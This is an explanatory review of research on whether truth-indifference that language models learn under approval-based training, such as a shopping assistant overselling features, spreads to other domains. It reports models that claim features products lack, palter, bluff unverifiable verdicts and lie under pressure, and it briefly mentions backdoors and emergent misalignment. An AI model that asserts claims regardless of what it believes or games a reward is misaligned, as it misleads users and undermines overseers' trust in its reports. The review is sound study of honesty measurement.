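# Whether truth-indifference learned in one domain generalizes across a model's behavior

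## What truth-indifference is and what it would mean for it to spread

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing and then train it further to suit some purpose, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. People may rate an answer highly because it is right, but also because it sounds confident or is what they hoped to hear. When the highly rated answer is not the correct one, training can teach a model truth-indifference, which means making claims that do not depend on what the model represents as true. It is an open question whether a model that learns truth-indifference in one setting also shows it in settings where that behavior was never rewarded.

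Suppose a shopping assistant has a table of each phone's features, while the customer sees only the price. The developers reward the assistant when customers are satisfied, and customers are most satisfied, when they ask, if they hear that the cheapest phone has the feature they want. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant of roughly this kind and found that, after such training, it claimed desirable features far more often, including ones the phones lacked. Now suppose someone asks the same model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model may answer from what it takes to be true about the medicines, or it may offer reassurance because its training rewarded reassurance. Its behavior as a shopping assistant doesn't show which it will do.

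### The liar and the bullshitter

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described indifference to truth in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a short book in 2005. He distinguished the liar, who has to pay attention to the truth because lying means asserting what one believes to be false, from the bullshitter, who says whatever serves the purpose, which may well be true. Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit a greater threat to truth than lying. He also thought that too much bullshitting could weaken a person's capacity to tell the truth at all, which is similar to asking whether truth-indifference learned in one domain spreads through a model's behavior. He offered this as an observation, without experimental evidence.

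Frankfurt first treated lying and bullshitting as mutually exclusive but later gave that up. He conceded that advertisers decide what to say without caring what is true, and that they are also lying when they happen to know their product is bad. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) explores a way of drawing the line that allows for this overlap. In its example, Louise wants to sell a traveller an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. She would have said the same thing for the same reason if she had believed it, so she is both lying and indifferent to the truth. Jerry, who invents a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation, is only lying. If the dinner were real, he would mention it because it was real.

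That test depends on the speaker's reasons, which are hard to observe in a model. Researchers can measure only whether a claim changes when the belief does, which is a coarser test. It cannot distinguish Louise from Jerry on a single statement, since he too would have mentioned the dinner either way. The difference starts to show over many statements, because the claims of someone who is usually guided by the truth and occasionally lies mostly change with their beliefs, unlike those of someone who says whatever sells umbrellas.

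The philosopher Michael Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, and they distinguished two kinds. "Hard" bullshit involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when a student who has not done the reading tries to pass for one who has. "Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. The soft kind is much easier to ascribe to a machine, perhaps too easy, since even a stone lacks concern for truth. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) argues that the charge against ChatGPT has implausible implications even on its own terms. That dispute is about whether a whole class of systems deserves the label. An experiment can settle the narrower question of whether one model's claims follow its beliefs less closely after a round of training, without anyone deciding what ChatGPT intends.

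### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Several other failures look much like truth-indifference from the outside. Suppose a customer asks whether a phone is waterproof.

| Failure | What the model takes to be true | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The phone is waterproof, because the table contains a mistake | "Yes, it is." |
| Hallucination | Nothing definite; it has no information | "Yes, to a depth of three metres," a figure with no source |
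| Lying | The phone is not waterproof | "Yes, it is," so that the customer will believe it |
| Paltering | The phone is not waterproof | "Plenty of our customers take it to the beach," which is true |
| Sycophancy | The phone is not waterproof, but the customer has just said it must be | "You're quite right, it is." |
| Truth-indifference | Either | "Yes, it is," and the answer would have been the same whatever the table held |

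The same false statement can belong in several rows. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, and the false belief serves that objective. The output is identical in all three cases, so we cannot distinguish them by counting false statements.

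The rows also overlap. Sycophancy is often truth-indifference in which the user's opinion determines the answer. Liang and colleagues point out that a model that hallucinates may be stating a falsehood it believes, which is an honest mistake, or stating one regardless of what it believes.

Liang and colleagues count paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, as a form of "machine bullshit", along with empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers ("studies suggest it may help") and claims without evidence. But a speaker has to track the truth quite closely to choose true statements that mislead. On the strict definition, a rise in paltering is therefore evidence of misleading behavior but only weak evidence of indifference to the truth.

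### How training could teach it

A model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights so that answers like those in the examples become more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from human ratings, or from a second model trained to predict those ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

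*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on RLHF, argues that indifference to truth is part of the design because ratings reward the impression of reliability and truth is not part of the reward. This is a fair description of the reward formula, but it doesn't establish that the resulting model is indifferent to truth. A rater who can check an answer will mark down a false one, so the reward then depends partly on truth. The shopping assistant is a bad case because the customer cannot see the table and so cannot check the answer. Even where the reward doesn't depend on truth, the model starts with habits from earlier training and may keep them wherever the new reward doesn't push against them.

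Truth-indifference can spread because the same set of weights produces all of a model's answers. Training the assistant to oversell a phone changes the weights that also produce its answer about the medicines. Nothing in the training procedure limits the lesson to phones or guarantees that it will affect other answers. Researchers call a change in behavior outside the training setting "transfer", and they have to measure it case by case.

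### What a model takes to be true

All of this depends on the phrase "what the model takes to be true", which some critics reject. They hold that a language model has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so the question of whether its claims depend on its beliefs does not arise.

A thinner notion of belief is enough for measurement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to mislead, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. By this definition, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it says so when asked directly and also sends a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the French capital. The definition leaves open whether anything in the model resembles human conviction.

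It could still fail in practice, if models' answers were too erratic to reflect any stable belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this by giving each model 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would score higher. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number per case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the rest. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, and much lower for weaker models. So the objection has some force for small models, which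 many training experiments use.

There are three common ways to measure a model's belief. The simplest is to ask neutrally several times and check whether the answers agree. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, one plainly stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Another way is to ask a multiple-choice question and record how much probability the model puts on each option as the first piece of its reply. This gives a graded belief, such as 0.8, instead of only "yes". The third is to use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property such as truth from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

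Each of these methods can mislead. A probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth in its training examples. The other two methods rely on the model's own answers, so if truth-indifference spread far enough to affect the neutral questions too, researchers would mistake the pleasing answer for the model's belief. Beliefs also shift within a conversation. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from the reasoning the model had happened to write just before. A belief elicited in a fresh conversation may therefore differ from the one the model held when it made its claim.

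Asking a model why it gave an answer is even less reliable, so questions about subjects such as phones and medicines are better evidence than questions about its motives. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had LLMs choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other qualities. A simple statistical model of each LLM's earlier choices predicted its new choices 80 percent of the time. The quality that the LLM named as decisive matched the one identified by the statistical model in only 61 percent of cases.

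### Measuring indifference: the Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. For each of a set of statements they record the model's belief *p*, a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true, and its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the point-biserial correlation between belief and claim, that is, the ordinary correlation for the case where one of the two quantities takes only two values:

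*r* = (mean belief where the claim is yes − mean belief where the claim is no) ÷ σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and *q* is the share of claims that are "yes". An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they hardly follow them.

To see how it behaves, suppose the model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Their standard deviation is about 0.354.

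| Claims, in the same order | *r* | BI |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the average belief is 0.85 behind a yes and 0.15 behind a no. The gap of 0.7, divided by 0.354 and multiplied by √(0.5 × 0.5), gives an *r* of 0.99. In the middle row, the averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so a yes carries almost no information about what the model believes. The model in the bottom row always says the opposite of what it believes. Its index is as low as the honest model's because its answers depend just as closely on its beliefs, but its *r* is negative, while the honest model's is positive.

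The index is undefined for a model that says yes to everything, because there are no "no" answers to average and √(*q*(1 − *q*)) is zero. Yet such a model is about as indifferent to truth as a shopping assistant can get. The index also gives odd scores to models close to that extreme. With the same four beliefs, a model that says yes to the first three statements and no only to the last scores about 0.35, which is fairly low for a model that asserts a claim it gives a one-in-five chance. It helps to report, alongside the index, how often the model claims the feature when the table shows that the product has it, when the table shows that it doesn't, and when the table doesn't mention it, as Liang and colleagues do.

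Researchers can test whether truth-indifference spreads by computing the index separately in each setting. If shop training raises the index for phones but leaves it unchanged for medicines, the indifference has not spread from shopping to medicine.

### Separating honesty from accuracy: MASK

Many tests that developers have presented as tests of honesty only check whether answers are correct, so a model that knows more looks more honest. Ren and colleagues built MASK, a benchmark of about 1,500 test cases, to measure honesty separately from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

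Each case centres on a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. A pressure prompt creates a situation where a false answer would be convenient. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six varieties: some prompts ask about well-known facts, some give the model private facts and a reason to hide them, and others have it defend an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation. The researchers also ask about the same proposition three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions if the answer is a plain yes or no. A second language model then records which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answers.

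A model is honest if what it says under pressure matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the facts. If the poverty rate is 11.4 percent, a model that always says 9 percent is honest but inaccurate. A model that says 11.4 percent when asked neutrally but "under 5 percent" when writing a press release for a politician is accurate, but it has lied. A model whose neutral answers disagree with each other counts as having no belief, and one that dodges under pressure counts as evasive. Neither counts as lying, so a model can keep a low lie rate by being vague or inconsistent. The automatic verdict agreed with the researchers' in 86.4 percent of the 150 cases they labelled by hand.

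MASK covers only explicit falsehoods and excludes omission by design, so a model skilled at misleading people with true statements would pass. Shi and colleagues found the same gap in most of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed. All of them test for made-up content, but only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. MASK also scores just one proposition per case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a scenario about rodents at a church in which the model did not lie about whether the staff knew of them, but did invent a collaboration with pest control. MASK scored the answer as non-deceptive. The paper acknowledges that this matters less for comparing models with one another, which is how Ren and colleagues mostly use the test.

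MASK also can't distinguish truth-indifference from deliberate lying, because all of its pressure prompts push toward a falsehood. A model that says whatever the situation calls for will contradict its beliefs on such prompts, and so will a deliberate liar. Telling them apart would require matching prompts in which the convenient answer is true. The indifferent model would give the convenient answer on those too.

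### What spreading would look like

Suppose the assistant gives worse medical answers after its training in the shop. That alone would not show that indifference had spread. The extra training may have damaged what the model had learned about medicine, in which case its beliefs have changed and its claims still follow them. Or any further training on phones might have had the same effect, whatever it rewarded. Testing for spread requires comparing the shop model with a matched control, a model trained in the same way on the same questions but with true or sound answers. If the shop model's medical claims follow its medical beliefs less closely than the control's do, something has carried over from the shop training.

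Truth-indifference learned in one domain could spread to others to three different degrees. The first possibility is that it stays local. The model may have learned something like "when selling, say yes", while its claims outside sales still follow its beliefs. Correcting the reward for sales would then fix the model, and its unreliable sales claims would be no reason to distrust what it says about medicines.

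Truth-indifference may be several partly linked habits. An assistant that learned to agree with customers might agree with a patient who is sure that antibiotics will cure a cold, yet still give the correct dose when asked for one. Which habits are linked could depend on the topic, the kind of pressure or the kind of statement. In that case, a flattery test would be weak evidence about whether a model invents sources until someone had measured how strongly the two behaviors are correlated.

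Honesty may instead be a single trait, in which case training that makes a model more likely to flatter users would also make it more likely to lie under pressure and invent sources. This is the most worrying possibility, because a careless reward in training a model to sell phones would be enough to make its medical advice less truthful. It would also be the easiest to fix, because training for honesty in one setting should improve honesty in others.

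## Theory: when reward teaches bluffing, and why it might spread or stay local

Before truth-indifference can spread, training has to produce it, and rewarding answers that nobody can check doesn't always do so. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a condition for when it does. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to judge whether a short computer program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which anyone can confirm by running it. Or it can answer "correct", which tests can't confirm because they can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. A reward based on tests therefore always rewards the model for bluffing "correct" on a buggy program whose fault the tests miss.

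### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

The condition depends mainly on three quantities:

- *b* is the payment for the verdict that the reward doesn't check, here "correct".
- *r* is the payment for an honest attempt that passes the check, here "buggy" with an input that really makes the program fail.
- *p* is the share of the model's honest attempts that pass.

A bluff earns *b* for certain, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

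*pr*/*b* > 1 + κ

The term κ (kappa) represents the influence of other questions, where the unchecked verdict happens to be right. If κ is zero, honesty grows when the average attempt earns more reward than a bluff.

This follows from how their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), assigns credit. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose half the answers in a group are bluffs, *b* is 1 and *p* is 0.66. If *r* is 1.39, an attempt earns 0.92 on average, so bluffs tend to beat the group's average and become more common. If *r* is 1.6, an attempt earns 1.06 on average, so bluffs tend to fall below the group's average and become less common.

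Bottman and Oblomkov ran nearly this comparison on a model with 3 billion parameters, using logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion can be derived from given facts and rules. Answering "derivable" earned a reward of *b* even without a valid proof, while answering "underivable" earned *r* only with a valid demonstration. The model initially recognised about 94 percent of the underivable puzzles. That share fell to 20, 36 and 47 percent in three training runs with *r*/*b* at 1.39, and to 71 and 77 percent in two runs with *r*/*b* just above 1.6. When they first trained the model to produce valid demonstrations more often, raising *p* to 0.77, it stayed honest in all three runs at the 1.39 ratio. So a reward that teaches a model to bluff may not do so if the model is more skilled to begin with.

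They tested the rule in seven conditions: four versions of the logic task, two code models, and a set of school mathematics problems on which the model could abstain. They counted a run as collapsed if it ended at most 20 percent honest, and no run that began with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed. In the mathematics test, the safe answer was "I don't know", so collapse there meant falsely claiming ignorance. Under the harshest penalty for wrong answers, the model abstained on at least 99 percent of new problems, including every one it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training.

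These models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many conditions were run only once. For the code models, the experiments show only that the threshold lies between 0.95 and 2.

### The race, and what remains after a collapse

The success rate *p* can rise during training because a checker rewards only valid attempts. But while *pr*/*b* is below 1, attempts also become rarer. Honesty recovers if *pr*/*b* passes 1 while the model still makes enough attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. On the easier puzzles, at a starting value of 0.95, four runs fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent.

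A control experiment tested whether the improvement in attempts was responsible by replacing the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but better attempts did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs stayed honest or became honest again, while honesty collapsed in all nine lottery runs. A human rater who can't tell a sound answer from an unsound one is more like the lottery than the checker.

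A collapsed model calls almost every puzzle "derivable", so its verdict no longer depends on the puzzle. The model could be indifferent to the truth, or it could have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart. To check, the researchers applied a probe, trained on the easier task before RL began, unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given a random derivable puzzle and a random underivable one, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92 to 99 percent of the time. The models still represented the distinction internally, which points to indifference. But the underivable puzzles' scores had also moved toward "derivable", far enough that the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55 to 98 percent of them. Because the models' internal states had shifted some way toward what they were asserting, the evidence that their beliefs stayed intact is good but not conclusive.

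### How training on one question changes the answer to another

The term κ describes a small case of spread. When training rewards the model for answering "correct" on correct programs, it adjusts weights that the model also uses to judge buggy ones. This makes the model more likely to bluff by answering "correct" on buggy programs too.

Let *x<sub>j</sub>* be the log-odds that the model answers "buggy" on program *j*. Its gradient, *g<sub>j</sub>*, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises *x<sub>j</sub>* fastest. If *P<sub>i</sub>* is how hard the reward pushes the verdict on program *i* toward "buggy", and η is the size of the training step, then to a first approximation

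change in *x<sub>j</sub>* = η × Σ<sub>i</sub> *P<sub>i</sub>* (*g<sub>i</sub>* · *g<sub>j</sub>*)

The product *g<sub>i</sub>* · *g<sub>j</sub>* is large when the two gradients point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. So a lesson about one program carries over to another to the extent that the two verdicts depend on the weights in the same way. Replacing these products with averages for each kind of pair gives

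κ = *s* × (*W<sub>o</sub>c*) / (*W<sub>t</sub>b*)

Here *s* is the coupling, meaning how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs. *W<sub>t</sub>* and *W<sub>o</sub>* measure how many buggy and correct programs, respectively, still get mixed verdicts. A program that the model always judges the same way adds nothing to either, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. *c* is the reward lost by giving the wrong verdict on a correct program. The exact condition also uses a version of *p* that gives more weight to programs with mixed verdicts.

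For one of the code models, *s* was 0.89, *W<sub>o</sub>*/*W<sub>t</sub>* was 1.04 and *c* equalled *b*, which makes κ about 0.92. Multiplying *r*/*b* = 1.7 by the weighted success rate of 0.67 gives 1.14, which is above 1 but well below 1.92. As expected, the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66 percent to zero. Then, as its verdicts on correct programs became nearly unanimous, κ shrank, and the share rose back to 39 percent by the end of the run.

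Removing the correct programs from training shows the spread more directly. With the same rewards, the model called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy within ten steps. But it also began to call correct programs buggy, although it was no longer training on any. It judged 80 percent of them correct before training and none after thirty steps.

Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a milder version of the same effect even when correct programs are present. From the measured couplings, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the effect would start when *pr*/*b* passed about 2.2. At 2, both code models judged correct programs about as well as before. At 3, the larger reward for honest fault-finding had taught them to find faults that weren't there, and they recognised only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs.

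All of this spread is within one task. The coupling is probably so close to 1 because the two kinds of program share one question and the same two possible verdicts. The experiment didn't measure coupling between different tasks, such as a sales question and a medical one, and it could be far smaller. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, coding and logic and compared the resulting weight changes. After RL, the changes for different subjects were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001, where 1 would mean the same direction. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers, the similarities were between about 0.1 and 1 in absolute value.

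In the same experiments, RL on mathematics alone raised the model's science score from 34.9 to 42.5 percent. Nearly perpendicular weight changes evidently don't prevent training in one subject from affecting another, so they don't guarantee that a bad lesson from RL will stay local. The experiments also rewarded correct answers, and rewarding pleasing ones might change the weights differently.

### Why the lesson might spread widely

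One reason bluffing might spread widely is that a broad change can be easier to learn than a narrow one. To oversell phones and nothing else, a model has to change how it answers and also restrict that change to phones. If every training example is about phones, the restriction earns no reward. The code model that never saw correct programs during training is a small example of what can happen when a model's training data includes nothing to keep its other answers from changing.

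Soligo and colleagues (2026) made this argument about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to bad behavior on unrelated questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument as saying that the model learns the broad solution because the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, reaches it more easily than the narrow one.

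*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests a plausible mechanism by which truth-indifference could spread. The paper examined several cases in which models generalized surprisingly far after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. In many cases, the training had in effect added one constant vector to the model's activations, whatever the input, and this pushed the model toward a general concept. The model doesn't need to recognise the training domain for such a vector to apply. But a constant vector was also enough to produce backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A uniform change inside a model can therefore still produce behavior that depends on the situation, so this mechanism doesn't guarantee wide spread.

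If narrow solutions were about as easy to reach as general ones, some training runs should reach them. To look for such runs, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell. They searched for a run that fit the advice better than another run did yet behaved better on unrelated questions. On a set of 24 questions, the largest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to about 4 points or less, so most of the apparent advantage was probably noise. In general, the better a run fit the bad advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

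This modestly supports the argument from ease. Changing the learning rate alters the route training takes but adds no reward for staying narrow, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same solution. They searched with only one model and one dataset, and used only LoRA. Training on harmful financial advice also teaches something different from indifference to truth.

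The other main argument that truth-indifference would spread widely treats training examples as evidence about a character. A language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of people. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), later training mostly refines one such character, the assistant. Training the assistant to give a certain answer makes the model more likely to portray the kind of character who would give it. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to reply "I don't know" would produce a character more willing to lie, while training it to reply "I can't say" would not.

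On this view, an assistant that can see the feature table and says "yes" regardless of what it shows resembles a dishonest salesperson, who might well lie about other things. If the table were missing from the training examples, the same answers would also fit a sincere salesperson who knows little about phones, so an identical reward could teach a different lesson about character. The prompt matters too, because writing one-sided sales copy is no evidence of dishonesty if the prompt openly asks for it.

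Experiments give the persona account some support, but as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, the account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be or whether that character will explain all of the model's behavior. Both arguments also rely on emergent misalignment, which may be less robust than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in the length of the training answers explained much of the effect.

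### Why it might stay local

The simplest argument that bluffing stays local is that the model learns to do it only for a certain kind of question. Conversations in the shop contain product names, a feature table and a hopeful customer. The model can use these cues to decide when to say yes, and still answer medical questions as it did before.

Zhu and colleagues cite a theoretical reason to expect RL in particular to change a model little. Under certain conditions, RL with pass-or-fail rewards converges on the solution whose answers differ least from the original model's. This offers limited protection against spread, because the result concerns only answers on the trained task. A small change in how a model talks about phones could still come with a change in how it talks about medicines.

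Even if a model's behavior depends on the characters it portrays, what it learns in one domain could stay there. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, which could affect what she says on other subjects. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so no character is lying, and Alice remains honest about everything else.

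Bluffing could also spread to some questions more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that when a test question's internal representation overlapped more with those of the training prompts, fine-tuning tended to shift the two in more similar directions. The relationship was strong in a middle layer of the model and much weaker in the last one. They measured activations, so the result doesn't show that harm spreads in the same proportion, but it suggests that a medical question phrased like a sales enquiry is at more risk than one phrased like an exam.

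### What each account predicts

Applied to the shopping assistant, the accounts lead to different expectations about where unsupported claims should turn up and what should prevent them.

| Account | Where unsupported claims should appear | What should limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gradients | Questions whose answers depend on the weights in a similar way, perhaps other yes-or-no questions | Training on similar questions where "yes" is wrong |
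| Ease of optimization | Many subjects, wherever the training data leaves the model free to change | Mixing in honest answers on other subjects |
| Character | Other things a dishonest salesperson might do, such as inventing a source | Prompts that openly ask for a sales pitch |
| Local mapping | Conversations that resemble the shop | Correcting the shop reward |

The accounts are compatible, since a change of character may be the broad solution that is easy to learn. But some questions would distinguish them. Suppose two medicines are dangerous together and the model knows it. If asked whether they are safe to combine, a model that had learned to favor the word "yes" would say yes, and so would one that had taken on the character of a reassuring salesperson. If asked whether the combination is dangerous, the first would still say yes, which is now true, and the second would say no. A model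 that applied its lesson only in the shop would answer both questions correctly.

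## Experiments that reward approval or persuasion

The most direct test of whether truth-indifference spreads is to reward a model for pleasing or persuading people in one setting and then question it in another. Two research groups have done roughly this. Liang and colleagues studied shopping assistants trained to satisfy customers, and Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to win convictions in a simulated court. Other experiments measured how such rewards affect truthfulness in the setting where they apply, which helps in judging how large and reliable that initial effect is.

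### What the reward did inside the shop

Each of the 1,200 shopping scenarios offers three products, with a table describing eight features of each. For the cheapest product in each scenario, Liang and colleagues varied whether the table showed that it had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about it. Another language model then judged whether the assistant had claimed the product had the feature, denied it, or left the question open. The assistants were the open models Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b.

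The table gives the percentage of replies that claimed the feature, before and after training with RLHF.

| What the assistant could see | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

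In one scenario, the customer wants a microwave with a quick-start button. The assistant can see that two of the three models have one but has no information about the third, which is the cheapest. Before the training, the assistant named the two models and said the feature was not clearly specified for the third. After the training, it said all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

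Neither model became completely indifferent, which would have meant claiming the feature equally often in all three rows. The gap in how often the assistants claimed the feature for products that had it and for products that lacked it shrank from 76 percentage points to 30 for Llama-3-8b, and from 58 to 24 for Llama-2-7b. The facts still influenced what the trained assistants said, but only about 40 percent as much as before.

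The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The index is near 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs and near 1 when they don't. Liang and colleagues estimated these beliefs from the model's answer probabilities on a direct question about the feature. They concluded that the training had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

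To have a "belief" in this experiment, the model only had to read a fact from its prompt, which is easier than recalling whether two medicines are safe together. The question also offered only "yes" and "no", so a model that had no information about the feature still had to pick one. The experiment is good evidence that the training made the assistant's answers depend less on what it could see, but it is weaker evidence about facts that a model has to remember.

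Customers gave more than 80 percent of the trained assistant's replies the top satisfaction rating, but misleading replies did more damage than before training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value that customers got from their choices. On the study's scale, paltering (misleading with true statements) reduced that value by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it, while the reduction from unverified claims barely changed. A warning about false statements alone would therefore have missed the most harmful part of what the assistant learned.

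### How much of it left the shop

Liang and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8b, before and after its shop training, on two sets of prompts from outside the shop. The first, their own BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson, a financial adviser and a health consultant. The second consists of political prompts, including statements about human rights, questions of political opinion and conspiracy theories. A judge model checked each reply for empty rhetoric, paltering, weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "many experts say") and unverified claims. All four were more common on both sets after the training.

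A simple ratio shows how much of the change carried over:

transfer ratio = change outside the training setting ÷ change inside it

A ratio of 0 means the habit did not increase outside the shop, and a ratio of 1 means it increased as much outside as inside. Paltering, for example, rose by 57.8 in the shop and by 7.9 among the other assistants, a ratio of about 0.14.

| Form | Rise in the shop | Rise among other assistants | Transfer ratio | Rise on political prompts | Transfer ratio |
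|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 0.14 | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 0.17 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 0.24 | 6.1 | 0.15 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 0.37 | 9.8 | 0.37 |

These ratios assume that the increases are in percentage points. Liang and colleagues write them only with a percent sign, but they plot each form as a share of replies, so they probably mean percentage points. If the increases were relative, the ratios would be hard to interpret, because a 10 percent increase in a common form can add more replies than a 50 percent increase in a rare one.

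Measured in percentage points, the results fit partial generalization. Some of the change carried over from the shopping task to other settings, but most of it didn't. For three of the four forms, less carried over to the political prompts than to the other assistant roles, as one would expect if a habit weakens with distance from its training. Many of the BullshitEval roles are sales jobs. In one scenario, the assistant is trying to sell a used red car with engine misfires, which closely resembles the shopping task. The political prompts are a more demanding test because they involve no product or customer.

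Weasel words are the exception, with a ratio of 0.37 on both sets, but they are also the weakest evidence of indifference to truth. A cautious answer to a contested political question may reasonably include "many people believe". People also find weasel words hard to identify. When Liang and colleagues had ten people judge each of 30 replies, the judges' agreement about weasel words was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement about the other forms was also low, between 0.11 and 0.18.

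The judge model agreed with the majority of those people in 90 percent of cases for unverified claims, 83 percent for weasel words, and 70 percent for paltering and empty rhetoric. That sounds too unreliable to detect a rise of 4 points, but steady errors mostly cancel when one compares two models. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of the replies that really palter and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't. Then

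measured rise = (*s* − *f*) × true rise

With *s* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.2, a true rise of 10 points would show up as 6. The judge would understate the change by the same proportion inside and outside the shop, so the transfer ratio would stay the same. But *s* and *f* may not stay constant. If the training made the model more effusive, and the judge tends to mistake enthusiasm for empty rhetoric, the measured rate could rise even if the true rate didn't.

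A more basic weakness is the lack of a matched control, since Liang and colleagues compared each assistant only with itself before training. Further training of any kind could well explain the changes of 4 to 10 points outside the shop, though it is unlikely to explain the large changes inside it. Prompts alone can have larger effects on the same benchmark. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by about 26 points in each model.

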